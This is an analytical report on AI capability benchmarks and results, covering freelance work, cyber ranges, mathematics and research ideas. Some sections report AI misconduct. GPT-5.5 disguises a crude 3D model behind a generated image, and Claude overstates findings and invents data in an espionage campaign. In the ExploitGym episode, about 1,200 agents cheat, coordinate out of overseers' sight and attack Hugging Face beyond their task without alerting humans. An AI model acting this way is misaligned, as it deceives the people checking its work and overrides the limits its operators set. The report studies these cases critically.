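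That score is impressive, but it is inflated because ties count in the AI's favour. Suppose that two equally good workers tie in 20% of comparisons. Each wins 40%, so each has a "win or tie" rate of 60%. The benchmark treats 50% as parity, but a worker with that score is slightly worse than the professionals. At 74%, the best model is at least as good as the professionals unless nearly half of all comparisons are ties.

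The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, for which clients had paid more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

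The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for the best agent at launch. Better models account for only part of this sixfold increase, because the harness also improved. It now lets agents operate graphical programs and adds a second agent to criticise each draft.

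The difference between 74% and 15.8% doesn't seem to come from whole projects being longer than single documents. The Center for AI Safety found that an agent's success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as the time a human needs rises, and if anything it rises slightly. Current agents can't do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a video game, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon for its benchmark. METR's time horizon works for software because longer programming tasks tend to be harder for AI, but that relationship doesn't hold for freelance work in general.

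The kind of work is a better explanation. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, which is what language models produce best. Much of the Remote Labor Index involves 3D models, video and sound, so an agent has to operate specialist software and look or listen closely to judge the result. GPT-5.5 got around this in a bathroom design by using an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model the client had asked for was crude and misshapen.

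A client who opened the right file would notice the problem immediately. An automated judge often doesn't, because it has the same trouble operating the software as the AI it is judging. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge until it agreed with human judges on older models' work, then tested it on newer models. The automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. As with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, better models seem to make it harder to tell finished work from work that only looks finished.

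The costs are less favourable to AI than the speed suggests. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and 15.8% of attempts were accepted. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), before paying anyone to identify the failures. The true cost must be lower, since most attempts finished within the budget, but with a median fee of $200, hiring a freelancer is often still cheaper.

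Neither benchmark measures a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could replace the worker. An architect, for example, has to find out what the client really wants, but the benchmark supplies this in a written brief.

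The choice of tasks also has a large effect on the score. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) selected tasks in fields where they think AI will earn the most money, such as chip design, law and trading, and the best model scored 12%. Such low scores may not last long. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They collected more than 60,000 ratings and found that AI was improving gradually across most of the tasks rather than suddenly mastering a few.

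### Running a business and forecasting events

In all of these tests, someone else sets the goal and the agent stops when it has finished the task. Running a shop has no such end point, and a careless order in the first month may not cause problems until the third. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested this kind of work in *Vending-Bench*, where an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee.

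The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, while the human baseline, a single person who played once, finished with about $840. But every model failed in some runs, badly enough to bankrupt a real shop. Typically the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, drew the wrong conclusion and never recovered. These failures did not coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. The models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's, but the pattern fits METR's gap between 50% and 80% reliability.

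Planning also depends on judging what is likely to happen, and an AI system has outperformed people at this by winning one of the seasonal tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and are scored for accuracy. Looking up answers isn't enough to win, because nobody knows them when the questions open. The system's ability to keep updating its forecasts probably helped too. Metaculus scores a forecast over the whole time a question is open, which rewards revising every forecast whenever the news changes, and few people with jobs can do that for dozens of questions.

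A single win also involves some luck, and a forecasting tournament demands less than running a business does. The organisers choose the questions, which are largely independent, so a bad forecast on one doesn't spoil the next. The vending-machine agents, by contrast, failed mainly because their mistakes affected what came later.

### More code, but not many more users

He et al. (2026) reported in July that pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared body of code, had doubled at one firm where programmers used AI tools. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress doubled, since each change may be smaller and somebody still has to review them all.

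Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software work from coding through release to downloads and found that the gains from AI shrank at each stage. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

Part of the reason may be that writing code was never the slowest step. People also have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it, and AI speeds up these steps much less than it speeds up coding. Users also have limited time, so new apps mostly compete for the same attention. If this is right, the extra value will stay small until the other steps get faster too.

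However, downloads are an imperfect measure of value. Companies write a great deal of software for their own use that nobody downloads, and a repair can be valuable without attracting new users. When Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, it started 10% faster, but Sumner said hardly anyone noticed. The new version also fixed a memory leak of about three megabytes that occurred each time a developer's program used Bun to package its code. A study of downloads would have found no benefit from either improvement.

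## A simulated network attack and large groups of agents

In the projects described so far, nobody was trying to stop the agent. The owners of a computer network want to keep intruders out, and one careless step can alert them. An attack also takes a long time, because the attacker has to move from one machine to the next, remember what each one contained and give up on routes that lead nowhere.

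In April 2025, Hack The Box, a company that trains security staff, held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, keeping pace with the humans, but did far worse than the humans on the final challenges, which took several steps. The figures come from Hack The Box, which was launching a related product.

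### The Last Ones

Security specialists practise on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can attack without harming anyone. AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from a first survey to complete control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 runs.

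A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Chance could easily explain the increase from three, but the newer version was probably better, because it also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed.

A small gain in reliability per step can double the number of finished runs. If all 32 steps are equally hard and the agent has to get every one right, it needs a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish 30% of runs and 98.4% to finish 60%.

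The 20 hours is an estimate, not a measured human time, so these results don't show that AI beats human experts on the range. They are also weak evidence about attacks on a defended network. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the agent starts with access to the network. An agent that tries everything without hiding its activity does as well as a stealthy one, though a real company might cut it off within minutes. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and that the results didn't support a stronger claim.

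### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so.

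| Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

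An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The model's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The jump from 0% to 100% success probably exaggerates the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The range is a single problem, so a small difference in ability may decide whether a model always fails or always succeeds. The security testing company Irregular ran both models on a set of complete attack scenarios, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in another Irregular test.

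Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to an alarm. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and one standard Windows protection was off. The network was small and had no real users. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

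Because AISI had planted no route, the models had to discover one. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. By the definitions in this report, this counts as insight as well as execution. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route. But the reviewers were checking a design, and may have spent far less than 15 hours trying to break in.

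### The espionage campaign

Attacks on real organisations show some of what simulated networks leave out. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

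Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to gain further access, and which data to take.

These decisions took little time in two worked examples. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In the other, 2 to 6 hours of AI work needed 5 to 20 minutes of human attention. People therefore accounted for about 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples, compared with an estimated 10% to 20% of the whole effort. Choosing targets and setting up the system may account for the difference.

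The share of work is an unreliable measure of who was in charge. An agent that checks a thousand machines performs far more operations than the person who decides which company to attack, but the decision matters more. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the campaign looked like "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction. Anthropic's own list of the decisions humans made supports her description.

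Anthropic writes that Claude also "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made data up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic gives no rate, so nobody outside the company can say how common this was. The attackers had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign predates the release of every model in the table above, so the problem may have become less common since.

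### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

GTG-1002 ran groups of agents under human supervision, but in July 2026 a much larger group formed without it. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of them found they could leave each other messages on a system they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

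These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They warn that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have overstated how impressive the coordination was.

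Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Many were given tasks that were impossible as set, as are an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks in ExploitGym. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and they used the board to search together.

The division of labour resembled that of a large firm. One agent, with plenty of its computing allowance left, took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this agent.

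However, the agents did much of the work without orders. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour, and only 25 of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most saw what the others were doing and chose a part to work on.

### What the group did quickly

Nobody has given a human team the same problem, so any comparison of speed is rough. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on 11 July, one agent found a first weakness at Hugging Face. By four that afternoon, most messages on the board were about the attack, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active there joined in. A company of 500 people could hardly drop its projects and reorganise around a new one in half a day.

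It probably helped that the agents were nearly all copies of one model with much the same goal. They often understood terse messages that would have confused an outsider. They also shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work.

The group could also run experiments that a single agent could not. Some tests were likely to wreck the agent's run, and others produced a result only after the agent had stopped, so an agent working alone would never have learned the outcome. To run these tests, "recruiters" on the board looked for agents that had little allowance left or thought they had already failed, and sometimes pressed reluctant ones to take part. One agent with a very large remaining allowance eventually agreed to give it up.

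The same habit of handing things on let the group keep working longer than its individual members could. An agent near the end of its run could leave its notes to another, and the work continued for days. The work slowed sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. By then, all 11 agents identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Another coordinator emerged the next day, but so many ordinary members were also missing that it is impossible to tell how much the group had depended on its leaders.

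### What coordination cost

A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 possible pairs, far too many for everyone to talk to everyone else. A shared board avoids this problem, but each agent then has to search through what all the others have written. The list of messages soon became so long that two agents independently invented personal mailboxes to get around it, though nobody ever wrote to the first one.

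Of the messages that the investigators could classify, only about a tenth reported a result, while more than half shared information or ideas and over a quarter were questions or requests. The messages that didn't report results may still have been useful, because an idea that saves a hundred agents an hour is worth many messages. But the leading coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

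Agents also got in one another's way, as they had during the port of Bun. Sumner had set the rules for the port, but the agents on the board made their own. An agent could own a piece of work, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. These rules worked well in one case, when an agent whose colleague had gone silent announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over the job. The colleague thanked it on returning. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

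Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They are less sure how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. The group did not achieve its main aim during the period they studied.

### What the group got wrong

That aim was unnecessary, because within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answer that ExploitGym expected for any of their tasks, and OpenAI had not included a check on how they obtained it. They did not submit the answer because, after reading the research paper on the test, they believed that the scoring system would make such a check. They spent the following days trying to get past this nonexistent check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find information about it.

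Other mistakes on the board were much shorter-lived. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of system restarts, the others rejected its theory soon after the restarts failed to arrive. The belief about scoring was much harder to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer. Agents passed the belief on to newcomers as established fact, and hundreds of agents planned around it. Adding agents increased the amount of work based on the mistake without making them more likely to discover it.

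A person at OpenAI could have corrected the mistake in one sentence, but would also have stopped the operation. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely held them back. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. The investigators searched all their records for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

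## Open problems in mathematics

The agents on the message board wasted days on a false belief because testing it would have ended their runs. Mathematical proofs are easier to test because anyone can check them one step at a time. That is why the critics of Altman's forecast expected AI to master mathematics before persuasion. Being easy to check also makes mathematics a good test of the view that AI lacks insight. If a model proves something nobody had proved before, researchers don't need a panel of judges to decide whether it was creative.

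### Known answers and open questions

Until recently, the hardest mathematical tests for AI used problems that somebody had already solved. The research institute Epoch AI launched one such test, FrontierMath Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all the FrontierMath tiers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September. If Tier 4 had a similar error rate to the other tiers, more than half of its original problems were sound, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

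Knowing that a problem has been solved makes it easier, because the solver can assume that existing methods are enough and that the solution is of a manageable length. The answer to such a problem is usually a number or a formula, which a model can sometimes guess from small cases without proving anything. An open conjecture, by contrast, may be false or may need methods that nobody has invented.

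Establishing that a problem is open can also be hard. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The model had in fact found solutions that others had already published.

### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by Erdős (1913–1996). The problems vary widely, and many of those that AI solved first were obscure and could be solved with only a small change to a well-known technique. For a fairer test, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 that he considered the most interesting and difficult. A person who solved any of these could publish the solution in a leading journal.

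In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had an offline library of 476,000 papers but no internet access. They had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language in which every logical step is spelled out. A small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. The checker accepted a proof only if it established exactly the statement the researchers had fixed in advance, so a model couldn't pass by cheating as GPT-5.6 Sol had in METR's tests.

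Checking proofs in Lean provides this certainty, but translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean. The model may therefore have failed some problems in the test because it couldn't translate correct ideas into Lean for $300.

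GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers then ran many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets.

| GPT-6 Astra | Solved | Success rate | Computing cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each, $300 limit | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | up to $20,400 | about $10,200 |
| All attempts | 5 of 68 | 7.4% | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

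The first row needs a correction because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used an older model's, which were about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third problem in that run for $405, but the researchers left it out of the score because the attempt went over the limit. At the actual prices, the whole run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, or about $12,000 per solution.

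Chance could explain a margin of two problems to none, but Astra solved the same two in all ten repeat attempts, once for as little as $47. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems produced no solutions. Success seems to depend much more on the problem than on luck, as it did in METR's software tasks, so spending more on repeated attempts soon brings poor returns.

### A proof about friends at a party

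A non-mathematician can follow the proof of one of the three further problems that Astra solved, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". The conjecture is about networks, and a party can serve as an example of one.

The conjecture concerns patterns of friendship that are connected and have no loops. Among five people, the pattern could be one host with four friends, or a chain in which each person knows the next. The conjecture says that if the guests at a party have more than three friends each on average, every such five-person pattern must occur somewhere at the party, possibly with extra friendships among the five. For a pattern of k people, the average has to be more than k − 2. An average of exactly three is not enough for five people, because the guests could sit at separate tables of four, with everyone friends with the whole of their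 own table and nobody else. Each guest would then have three friends, but no table would have room for a five-person pattern.

The proof uses every possible ordering of the guests in a line. In each ordering, a friend of the first person is "early" if the stretch of the line from the first person to that friend doesn't contain the pattern with the first person in a chosen role. The central claim is that the first person has at most k − 2 early friends, averaged over all the orderings.

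When the pattern is a host with four friends, the first person in line can be treated as the host. The first three friends are early and the fourth completes the pattern, so there are never more than three early friends. For other patterns, a particular order can exceed the limit, but the average never does. Astra's proof shows this by induction from smaller patterns to larger ones.

Every guest comes first equally often, so the first person's average number of friends equals the average for the whole party, which is 2m/n for n guests and m friendships. If the pattern did not occur, every friend would be early, and 2m/n would be at most k − 2. A party with a higher average must therefore contain the pattern.

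### Search, recombination and new concepts

Mathematicians can reach a new result by long search, using existing methods to work through a huge number of possibilities or complete an existing plan. They can also combine known techniques in a new way. More rarely, they find a new concept, a way of seeing the subject that also helps with other problems. If AI executes well but lacks insight, it should succeed at search, have some success at combining techniques, and fail to find new concepts.

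The party proof looks like recombination, since counting the same thing in two ways and arguing by induction are among the first techniques that students of the subject learn. The new part was deciding what to count, which specialists had missed for more than 60 years. Astra found it in only one of three attempts, after 20 hours, so it probably tried many approaches that failed, as people do. Nobody had given it the idea of early friends, so this is insight in the sense of finding a new result, and the claim that AI has no insight at all is wrong.

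Astra also produced four proofs of another conjecture, about the prime numbers that divide sums of pairs, in independent runs. Bloom's preliminary reading is that these proofs use three distinct arguments, which would be surprising if the model were only reproducing a partly memorized proof from its training text.

Evidence of new concepts is much weaker. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even famous problems can fall to a small, overlooked change in existing methods, and that experts need time to tell an important new idea from a repackaged one. They illustrate this with Erdős's oldest problem, from 1931, which is to choose n weights so that every combination has a different total. The weights 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and Erdős believed that the largest weight could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved him wrong with an argument about matrices, which are grids of numbers.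 While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, regular arrangements of points in space, and found that more natural. The viewpoint that others may be able to reuse therefore came from a person, although Astra had not been asked for one and the test rewarded only a valid proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI applied search on a far larger scale to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that a smooth flow can blow up.

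According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 100 agents first spent 50 hours on the easier case of a fluid without friction. OpenAI then ran roughly 10,000 agents on the full problem for 88 hours, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model took 17 hours to put the result into Lean. The main run amounts to about a century of continuous work by one agent. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts its cost at $6 million to $10 million, roughly 500 to 800 times the approximately $12,000 per solution in the first Erdős run.

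Mathematicians had already developed much of the approach. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out how a carefully designed outside force might make a fluid blow up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used this approach, with help from AI, to solve the frictionless case. OpenAI says it began its own effort after hearing rumours about their work. Buckmaster suspects that the company, or its agents, knew more about their approach than it admits, while OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. OpenAI's model probably deserves credit for the difficult final steps, but outsiders can't judge how much of the approach it found by itself.

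Specialists generally accept the proof because the Lean code passes, but many doubt its importance. The Clay Institute's rules allow an outside force on the fluid, whereas most experts care about the case without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the prize question settled but the main question still open.

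The written explanation also has problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does prove the result, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the proof in the paper is still unchecked, and nobody has explained the one in the code.

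### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9%. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

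The 9% is not comparable with Astra's 3% in the Erdős test because OpenAI chose the problems, included partial solutions, decided which results were significant and did not require a Lean proof for each. A company representative said about half of the results had been published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. The withdrawals are a small share of the total, but OpenAI found these errors in its own audit, and outside experts had barely begun to read the manuscripts.

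Bloom's list gives a better idea of what the release achieved, because he had finalized it in August. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, and OpenAI's release accounted for many of these, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That is a quarter of a list Bloom had designed to be hard. The figure counts every solution by anyone at any cost, so a model wouldn't necessarily score 25% on the test now.

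### What experts had confirmed by late November

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a turning needle can sweep out, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and released both for experts to study. The same day it claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. Also that month, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force.

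| Result | Announced | Machine check | Position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | 8 September | Passed | Widely accepted, though the code and the paper differ |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | Exists for many | Three withdrawn, 14 revised, many still unverified |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | About 1 million lines | Five physicists satisfied, written proof unpublished |
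| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 17 million lines, passed | Lean experts certify it, no readable proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | 20 November | Part of the evidence unreleased | No outside confirmation |

The Yang–Mills proof is the clearest example of AI completing an existing plan. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint (*AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*) that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He saw no similar groundwork for the other half of the problem and guessed that its solution was "pretty far off".

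The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a new concept from AI. In March, Terence Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If he was right, the proof contains a new idea of one of these kinds, but that idea may have come from Alpöge, who chose the approach and steered Claude for months. He says that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he doesn't yet fully understand the parts it worked out. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio describes the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). That sounds like recombination of existing ideas on a very large scale, though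 a new connection between old areas could also fit that description.

The check is very strong. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's developers and users ran several independent checkers and confirmed that the code states the problem correctly. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The Clay Institute will still wait at least two years after publication and ask for general acceptance before it considers a prize.

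### How hard had people tried?

An open problem has an unusual human baseline, which is everyone who has ever worked on it, with no time limit. That group includes many of the best mathematicians of the past 167 years for the Riemann hypothesis, but may be only two people who spent an afternoon on it for an obscure Erdős problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises this difficulty about the early AI successes, and Bloom tried to reduce it by choosing mostly problems that had received a lot of attention.

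The baseline also has a bias that no choice of problems can remove. Open problems are by definition unsolved by people, so an AI system can only match or outperform people on them. The comparison excludes the problems that mathematicians solve every year. Solving open problems shows that AI can go beyond what people have managed on particular problems, which is far from being better at mathematics in general.

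The First Proof contest has the opposite bias, in favour of people, because its ten problems came from mathematicians' own research and the contributors had already solved them but not published the solutions. Four AI systems entered the second round. For seven of the ten problems, expert referees accepted at least one answer. A fair comparison would give experts and models the same fresh problems and the same budget. At $300 each, the budget would pay for a few hours of the experts' time, and they would probably solve none of Bloom's 68 problems.

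Mathematicians disagree more about the value of the results than about whether they are correct. Bloom calls the solution of three well-known Erdős problems, including unit distance, a "watershed moment". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" linking branches of mathematics. James Maynard of Oxford, one of 25 Fields Medal winners who signed a statement criticising the AI companies' goals, objects that the point of the Navier–Stokes problem was the understanding behind the answer. Tao warns, in a passage Willison quotes, that people may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour is enough to set thousands of agents working on those ideas.

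Maynard's objection is a fair complaint about what mathematics has gained so far, but it doesn't show that the models lack insight. An unreadable proof can contain a brilliant idea, and finding that idea in a 17-million-line proof may take years. The Erdős test also leaves out the work that some mathematicians consider hardest. Daniel Litt writes that in his research "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" (the intermediate results on which a proof depends) is often much harder than proving them. Astra had to find such steps itself, but Erdős had already chosen the questions.

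## Research ideas and the choice of what to study

Most research has no ready-made list of questions and no program that can check the answers. A biologist has to pick a question, guess which approach might answer it and spend months finding out. Colleagues may still disagree about whether the answer was worth having. If AI lacks insight, it should struggle most with this kind of work, but insight is also hardest to measure there.

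### Ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from AI with ideas from experts. The experts were 49 researchers who study how computers process language. Each received $300 to propose a new way of prompting language models within ten days, on one of seven topics such as coding and factual accuracy. They also competed for five $1,000 bonuses.

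An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide whether a person or the agent had written each one.

Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals without knowing their origin. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but neither difference was statistically significant.

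The experts did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent submitted only the top few of the thousands it generated, although only about 200 of every 4,000 were distinct.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66% to 72% for reviewers of finished conference papers. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting they found an idea (0.85) and barely with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

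### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

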